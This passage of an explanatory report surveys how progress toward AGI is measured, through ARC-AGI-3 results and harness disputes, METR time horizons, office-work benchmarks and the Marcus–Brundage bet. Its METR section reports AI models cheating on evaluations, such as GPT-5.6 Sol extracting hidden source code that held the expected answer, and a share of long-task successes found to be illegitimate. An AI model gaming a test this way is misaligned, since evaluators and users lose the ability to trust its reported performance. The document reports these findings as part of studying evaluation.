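Adding the scores makes sense if strengths can make up for weaknesses, while multiplying them makes sense if every ability is necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary average but warn that it can mislead. They write that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would still be severely impaired, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

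Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds this concern into the score itself. He uses a family of averages in which a single number, $p$, controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$,

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. If $p$ keeps falling, only the weakest score ends up counting. Fourati sees no reason to settle on one value, so his summary score averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

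$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve", because the integral is the area under a graph of the averages against $p$. A system with the same score in every ability gets that score as its AUC, while an uneven system gets a lower one.

| Model | Ordinary average ($p=1$) | $p=0.5$ | Geometric mean ($p=0$) | Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | Summary score |
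|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati gives GPT-5 an average of 58, one point more than the published total. His geometric mean is 16, rather than the 0 calculated above, because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. He does this because the formula breaks down at zero when $p$ is negative. A replacement a thousand times smaller would lower the geometric mean to 8.

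The summary score also depends heavily on whether the weakest ability scores zero or just very low. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its plain average would rise only from 58 to 61, but his summary score would jump from 24 to about 55. He is right that a serious weakness should count for more than it does in a plain average, but if one debatable zero accounts for half the result, readers learn more from the ten separate scores.

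As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the roughly 10% and 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence because his score and the puzzle scores measure different things. He also applies the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, which gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 67%. None of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model retains what it learns from one week to the next, and Fourati cautions that no such percentage measures progress towards AGI unless the tasks cover every essential ability.

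### Putting people through the same tests

Hendrycks and colleagues did not give their tests to a sample of well-educated adults alongside the models. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a procedure centered on such a comparison. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. They add two more that each draw on several of these, problem solving and social cognition. They would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

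Their procedure has three stages. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, testers calculate what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages with no overall score, so strength in one faculty can't hide weakness in another.

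Burnell and colleagues say that a system which lags behind people in even one faculty clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence. This may be too strict if lagging means scoring below the human median, which they describe as a significant weakness in any faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but most people would surely fall below the median in at least one. A machine that did the same could still be as general as most of the people in the sample.

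The paper's three example profiles are hypothetical, and it contains no scores for real systems. Burnell and colleagues were still working with academics on the private tests that the procedure needs. They say researchers have yet to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, tests a much smaller range of abilities but has results for both people and current AI systems. In line with Chollet's definition of intelligence, the foundation calls a system an AGI if it can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark made of short video games that nobody outside the foundation had played before.

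The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. She can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell. Nobody tells her what the keys do, which object she controls or how to win. After each action she sees what changed, and nothing moves until she acts again, so quick reflexes don't help. In one game, she might find out that clicking a green support removes it.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy, wordless tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has already discovered. The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, for up to a million steps, to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the 135 games are public, 55 are "semi-private",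 for tests that the foundation runs itself, and 55 are reserved for a competition.

According to *VISTA* (2026), the foundation recruited 486 members of the public for comparison. Ten people tried each game for the first time, with a hard limit of 30 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

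The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI finishes it in $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 or fewer gets full credit, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The foundation squares the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions to penalize trial and error heavily. It also gives later levels more weight and averages the results over all the games. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing credit.

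The baseline has changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the foundation originally used the second-best of the ten players. It now uses the median of the players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of players completed it. The new baseline is easier to match, but it still isn't an average person's standard, because players who gave up on a level don't count towards its median.

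### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% by the ARC Prize Foundation's revised figures. The original figures had put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, almost four times the previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls the Provider Adapter harness.

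The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra can keep notes and chooses what to put in them, but any reasoning it doesn't write down is gone by the next request. One note recorded the turn number, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing long tasks. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and condenses the older parts when the record becomes too long, a step called compaction.

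Astra has several settings for how much it reasons before acting, and the foundation tested six of them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The lowest result with the Provider Adapter is far above the highest with the Standard harness. How much the model could carry forward evidently mattered more than how much it reasoned about each move.

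The table also explains a disputed change in Astra's reported score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays a report that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.9%. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford attributed this and other revisions to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes until the score peaks. In this case, 98.6% is the result at maximum effort and 99.9% is the result at high effort. OpenAI did choose the highest of six scores, but the choice made little difference.

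The dispute over harnesses predates Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI said it had been puzzled by the low score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% by OpenAI's measurement. That is nearly a fivefold increase rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not come from the same games.

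Chollet answered that testers may use settings OpenAI offers to every customer, if they report them clearly along with the cost. He rules out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. An experiment with Duke University shows why he excludes such harnesses. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they did not.

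The memory features in the Provider Adapter are OpenAI's, and Live Science describes the adapter as closed to rival developers. But ARC Prize says its public testing code documents both harnesses and its leaderboard will report both kinds of result from now on. ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, because every model then plays under the same conditions. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

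The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human players had no notepad, but they kept their train of thought between moves. A person who lost it after every move and had to rely on notes would probably do much worse. The drawback is that 99.9% is then a score for OpenAI's whole system, including its memory features.

### Did Astra learn like a person?

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average, it took 51.7% fewer actions per level. Before the launch, the foundation thought that an AI might eventually solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person. Its staff now report that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

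Astra learned these games from less experience than a typical successful human, which is strong evidence against the complaint that AI systems need enormous numbers of examples to learn anything. But it cost much more than the human players. The test at high effort cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

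Astra may also have been better prepared, which would count against it under Chollet's definition, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what practice it had. The foundation suspects that practice distorted results on its earlier benchmarks. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* gives one clue that a model had trained on material from the earlier puzzles. Those puzzles use numbers for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark.

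Claude Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 may also reflect training on similar games. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public, and its gains were much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It did well on a game with familiar rules but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't establish how Anthropic trained the model. Astra came later still, so the same doubt applies to it. But human players also had practice with other games. One participant in a later study at first mistook an object for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games.

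That study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), compares how people and AI agents solve the games. Sixty-four people thought aloud as they played the 25 public games, and the study compared 144 successful human attempts with the published records of AI agents. Analogies to things outside the game appeared in 26% of the human attempts and 22% of the successful AI ones. People later corrected 11 of their 15 wrong conclusions about rules (73%), and the successful agents corrected 451 of 593 (76%).

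People and AI agents differed most clearly in how they described the rules. In half of the human attempts, players relied at some point on a rough idea, such as that an enemy follows the player's path. Only 14% of the successful AI attempts contained anything so vague. One agent recorded an enemy's patrol as five row coordinates and a round trip of eight moves. This might reflect a real difference in thinking, or it might arise because people talking aloud seldom recite coordinates, while an agent that works by writing has good reason to record them. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify much of the material and found few errors in the samples they checked by hand.

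ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Each game has fixed rules and a fixed goal, and ARC Prize thinks the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, but these games require only a few. The foundation also originally said that an AI would beat the benchmark by matching human efficiency on the private games, and Astra's scores come from the semi-private ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the hidden competition as running offline on a single graphics processor for nine hours, which rules out a model like Astra that OpenAI serves from its own data centres.

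The foundation has always presented the series as a way to find abilities that people have and machines lack. The new benchmarks it is already considering, for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself, fit that purpose, though critics might accuse it of moving the goalposts. Such a benchmark can provide evidence that a system isn't an AGI but can't establish that it is one, because somebody may still find another ability that people have and the system lacks.

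### Keeping what has been learned

The most obvious candidate is the ability to store long-term memories, for which GPT-5 scored zero. A game of ARC-AGI-3 takes a person half an hour at most, and the next one starts from scratch. The scores measure how quickly a system learns, but not whether it would remember the game a month later or play similar games better after learning it. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text in front of them, and argue that an AI should also be capable of continual learning.

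Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not consider OpenAI's memory features a solution, even though Astra's results improved so much once it could build on its earlier reasoning. They use the term "capability contortion" for a strength that covers up a weakness. Their main example is a model that keeps a huge amount of text in its context window because it can't store anything permanently. They think this takes a lot of computation, is likely to overload the model's attention, and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

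Burnell and colleagues would judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. This resembles Brockman's view that where the memory is stored is a detail, and it seems right for most purposes, just as we don't fault a doctor for looking up a patient's history. This standard also fits the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues set. A system that saved an address in a file and produced it when the user asked again that evening would have done what the task describes. A current system might therefore score above GPT-5's zero if they tested it together with its stored notes.

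It is less clear that notes are enough for learning a skill. Reading the rules of tennis won't give you a decent serve. In a controlled test, people and AI systems could practise one set of games, then a month later play new games that share some of the same mechanisms. If the people did much better than newcomers but the AI systems, using their notes, did not, the gap in continual learning would be real and fairly easy to measure. ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show whether this gap exists, because every game is new to every player.

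### From a score to a claim

Astra's 99.9% supports some claims better than others. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes four uses of a score, each of which needs its own evidence: describing what happened on the test, measuring an ability, predicting performance elsewhere and guiding a decision. Astra's score is a reliable description of what happened on the test, since the foundation ran it itself on games it does not release. The score is less reliable as a measure of how efficiently Astra learns new things in general, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practised on similar games.

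Using tests to predict how a model will behave is harder still. The same paper cites a study by Jung and colleagues, who ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires written for people and compared the ranking with how the models behaved in matching tasks. The questionnaire results did not match the behaviour, and for sexism and racism the two ran in opposite directions. Human tests predict human behaviour because of how abilities and attitudes go together in people, and they may go together differently in a machine. Something similar may have happened with Astra. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had far outscored that model on ARC-AGI-3. A large gain in general intelligence should raise both scores, although an index that averages many tests may be slow to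 reflect a new ability.

Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones, because they don't always mean that a task is beyond current AI. In July, no leading model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard had got past the first of six levels in one of the benchmark's public games. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same game with retained reasoning and compaction, and the model solved all six levels.

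## Evidence from real work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and few people are paid to play games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The best-known evidence on how close AI systems are to meeting that definition comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks these systems can complete.

### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in about half of its attempts, where length is how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

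METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 50% horizon is $h$, since the formula gives one half when $t = h$. The number $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, read off the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

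| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
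| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 80% horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, the two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, a gentle slope that means reliability improves only slowly as tasks get shorter. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the model would reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 27 minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at very high reliability, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks. Which figure matters depends on how easily somebody can check the work. A programmer who can quickly see that an attempt has failed loses little by trying, but a clinic that can't check its agent's bookings needs reliability much closer to 100%.

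METR warns that the tasks behind these figures can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours is therefore better read as "at least 16 hours".

Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Earlier models cheated too. According to Metavert, METR found in a report covering February and March that at least 16% of apparent successes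 on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, reanalysed METR's data. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the recorded times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more secure than any single horizon figure, because the doubling time, about 129 days since 2023 in METR's data, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

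Progress can be uneven even when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive than the earlier growth.

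### Twenty steps at 98%

Long tasks are hard partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has twenty steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would fail about a third of 20-step tasks, assuming that errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. At 95% per step, it would succeed only 36% of the time.

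In practice, agents can correct their own errors. If an agent caught and repaired half of them, its effective success rate would be 99% for each step and 82% for all twenty. If it repaired nine in ten, the rate for all twenty would be 96%. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices, and an invoice sent to the wrong customer is harder to notice than a program crash because it produces no error message.

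Failures also tend to cluster in particular tasks. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. It is actually shorter than that, probably because some fairly short tasks need an ability the agent lacks. More care or a second attempt won't help much with those tasks.

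### Tests built from office work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and results that a computer can score. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when they are scored on the work as a whole. METR's *Notes* gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

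Other benchmarks are based on paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper, describes tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. An expert compares the AI's document, spreadsheet or other product with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and chooses the better one. The paper found in October 2025 that the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work. In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark made from real freelance projects. Its main score is the automation rate, the share of projects in which the AI's work is good enough to replace the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5%. *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional work in healthcare and finance, still cites that figure.

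The instructions probably explain part of why AI systems nearly matched experts on one benchmark and failed almost completely on the other. *DAYJOB* notes that expert graders rated 89% of the tasks in GDPval's public subset as well specified. Somebody had already decided what the client needed, which files were relevant and what form the answer should take, and these decisions are a large part of many jobs. The required quality also differs, because a draft can impress an expert and still need work before a client would pay for it. Both results predate Astra, so they are better evidence about how the two kinds of work differ than about what AI can do now.

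More recent benchmarks check the results an agent leaves on the computer. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) uses patterns of work from Zapier, a company that connects business programs. An agent might have to read a customer's email, look up company policy, update a sales record and put a meeting in a calendar. According to *ShellBench* (2026), AutomationBench has 600 public tasks in 47 simulated applications, and some of the records are deliberately misleading. The agent passes only if the right data end up in the right places. In April 2026, the best models scored below 10%.

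OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can complete entire workflows in ordinary programs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that it has 108 workflows, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the agent has to carry information from one program to another while the contents of the computer change, and the scoring checks many details of the final result. A score that gives credit for each correct detail can be much higher than the share of workflows the agent completes. Suppose a workflow has twenty details to check, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score would be 90%, but it would get every detail right in only 12% of workflows. An employer might accept partly correct work if someone can quickly find and fix the remaining errors, but for a task such as paying staff, the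 relevant figure is the share of workflows completed in full.

The broadest of these benchmarks, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), contains more than 1,000 tasks across 55 fields of non-physical work, developed with over 250 experts. In June 2026, agents fully passed less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier on average. That average includes weaker agents and excludes the easier tiers, so it doesn't mean that AI can do less than 1% of office work.

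Scores this low at a benchmark's launch are also a poor guide to scores a few months later, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. The April and June scores on these work benchmarks show that models of that time often failed at long office workflows, but they can't show that Astra does.

### Work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on tasks from their own staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 agents succeeded by themselves at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

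Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such data discredit forecasts based on time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Projections from METR's horizons and a general index of AI capabilities give task lengths 33 and 41 times greater.

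Some of this gap comes from whose work is timed. METR's professionals are seeing the code for the first time, and Naam mentions an estimate that someone who knows it well could be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then take one of METR's contractors more than two and a half hours. In that extreme case, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Naam is still right that a 50% or 80% horizon measured on METR's tasks doesn't apply directly to office work.

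A company can also get a lot out of agents that fail half the time, if its staff know when to use them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's 11-week investigation into how AI affects research at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and METR attributed most of the speedup to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. But humans still directed the research, and most of the benefit came from using AI as an assistant.

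Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The staff's estimate is also hard to interpret. If each person really did 12 times as much valuable work, one might expect progress to have more than doubled, unless a shortage of computing power or something else held it back. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, described in METR's *Featured Research*, the median worker reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the true effect is that large.

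### Engineering and judgement

Perhaps the strongest single example of AI doing real work is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In July 2026, news came that AI had helped rewrite Bun in another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. A port must preserve what the program does, and porting software of this size would normally be a long project for a team of experienced programmers.

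A port is also unusually well suited to AI agents, because the old program shows what the new one should do whenever that is unclear. An agent can run both, compare the results and keep correcting the new version until they match, which keeps errors from accumulating over thousands of steps. Somebody who asks for a new program has no old one to compare it with.

Research is harder because the correct answer is unknown. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. For each question, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

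This method avoids two weaknesses of other evaluations. The agents couldn't have seen the answers during training, and the graders knew the subject much better than an overworked conference reviewer would. But the graders had already answered the question their own way, which might have made them less receptive to a different approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and Kirgis and colleagues present the results only as early evidence.

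*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the findings. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

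A plausible reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, but it is harder when nobody can tell for months whether a research direction was good. Companies may find ways around this. Still, a system that is brilliant at engineering but can't tell which experiments are worth running would need a human researcher to direct it, so it would lack the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

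### Physical work and experience

The benchmarks above test work done on a computer. If "economically valuable work" includes nursing, plumbing and cooking, perfect scores on them would leave much of it untested. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time horizon measure to other areas, including robotics and self-driving cars. Horizons grew at broadly similar rates across these areas, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

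Even the tests of office work leave out experience on the job. METR compares its agents with a new hire or a freelancer who knows little about the project. An insider might be roughly ten times faster. A job that takes an employee ten hours in her first week might take her one hour after a year, because by then she knows the code, the clients and which colleagues to ask. An agent that succeeds at the ten-hour version matches her performance in her first week. To find out whether it could match her after a year, testers would have to leave it in the same job for months and see whether it improved. The agent's score also leaves out any time a company spends explaining the job to it.

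### Why adoption is slow

The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect from AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

One explanation is that organisations take time to change. A company has to connect agents to its records, decide who is responsible for their mistakes, retrain its staff and sometimes redesign the work. It pays for all this before it sees any benefit. On this view, AGI could already exist without changing profits much for a year or two.

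The other explanation is that agents can't yet do enough of the work. *Agents' Last Exam* argues that benchmarks have overstated what AI can do because they seldom measure sustained performance on valuable workflows. A company that tests an agent on its own invoices and finds it gets one in ten wrong may be right to wait.

AI companies help separate the two explanations, because their staff know the tools well and are eager to use them. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI in October would have cost $2,400 at customer prices, 62% more than in September. The median researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Slow adoption is clearly not the problem there. Yet the agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, and at three quarters of the tasks in one common kind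 of programming. Limited ability must therefore be part of the explanation elsewhere too. Organisational delay probably accounts for much of the rest, since most companies use agents far less than OpenAI does, even for work the agents can already do.

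## What experts, forecasters and agreed criteria say

People who disagree about AGI often choose their standard after seeing the results. Some have avoided this by writing down in advance what would change their minds.

### A bet on ten tasks

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, who later co-wrote the reply to the *Nature* article, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning.

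A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems won't qualify. The deadline is more than a year away, so the assessments below are provisional.

| Task | Standard | Claim to completion in late 2026 |
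|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately without spoilers | Ordinary adult | Plausible |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text | Ordinary adult | Strong |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | Plausible |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Strong for simple games |
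| Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Expert | Plausible |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert | Doubtful |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | Best humans | None |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Best humans | None |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Best humans | Weak |
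| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Best humans | Plausible |

The claim for novels is strong because Hendrycks and colleagues had already given GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the claim for games, although those games are turn-based, unlike many commercial ones. An agent writing a legal brief can avoid inventing cases by looking up every case it cites. The rewriting of Bun is closest to the programming task, but the agents had the old program to copy. The task also calls for 10,000 lines without a bug, which few human programmers would promise.

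Marcus and Brundage later made the mathematics task easier. It now covers 20 papers that rely mainly on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics. But the AI must correctly convert all 20 into a form a computer can check, so even a system that gets 95% of papers right would probably fail.

Three of the tasks call for prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries. Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must succeed at at least one of these three even if it does the other seven perfectly. A reader commenting on the bet objected that these tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. They make a win for Marcus weaker evidence than a win for Brundage. Both men agree that eight successes would strongly support the "general" in AGI, but Marcus could win even if AI matched a skilled professional in every field. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on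 Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

### Three out of four, by three different models

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events, and two of its questions have become standard references for the arrival of AGI. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a "weakly general AI" must do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

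- pass a Turing test of the standard required for the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can use knowledge of the world to work out what a sentence means
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play

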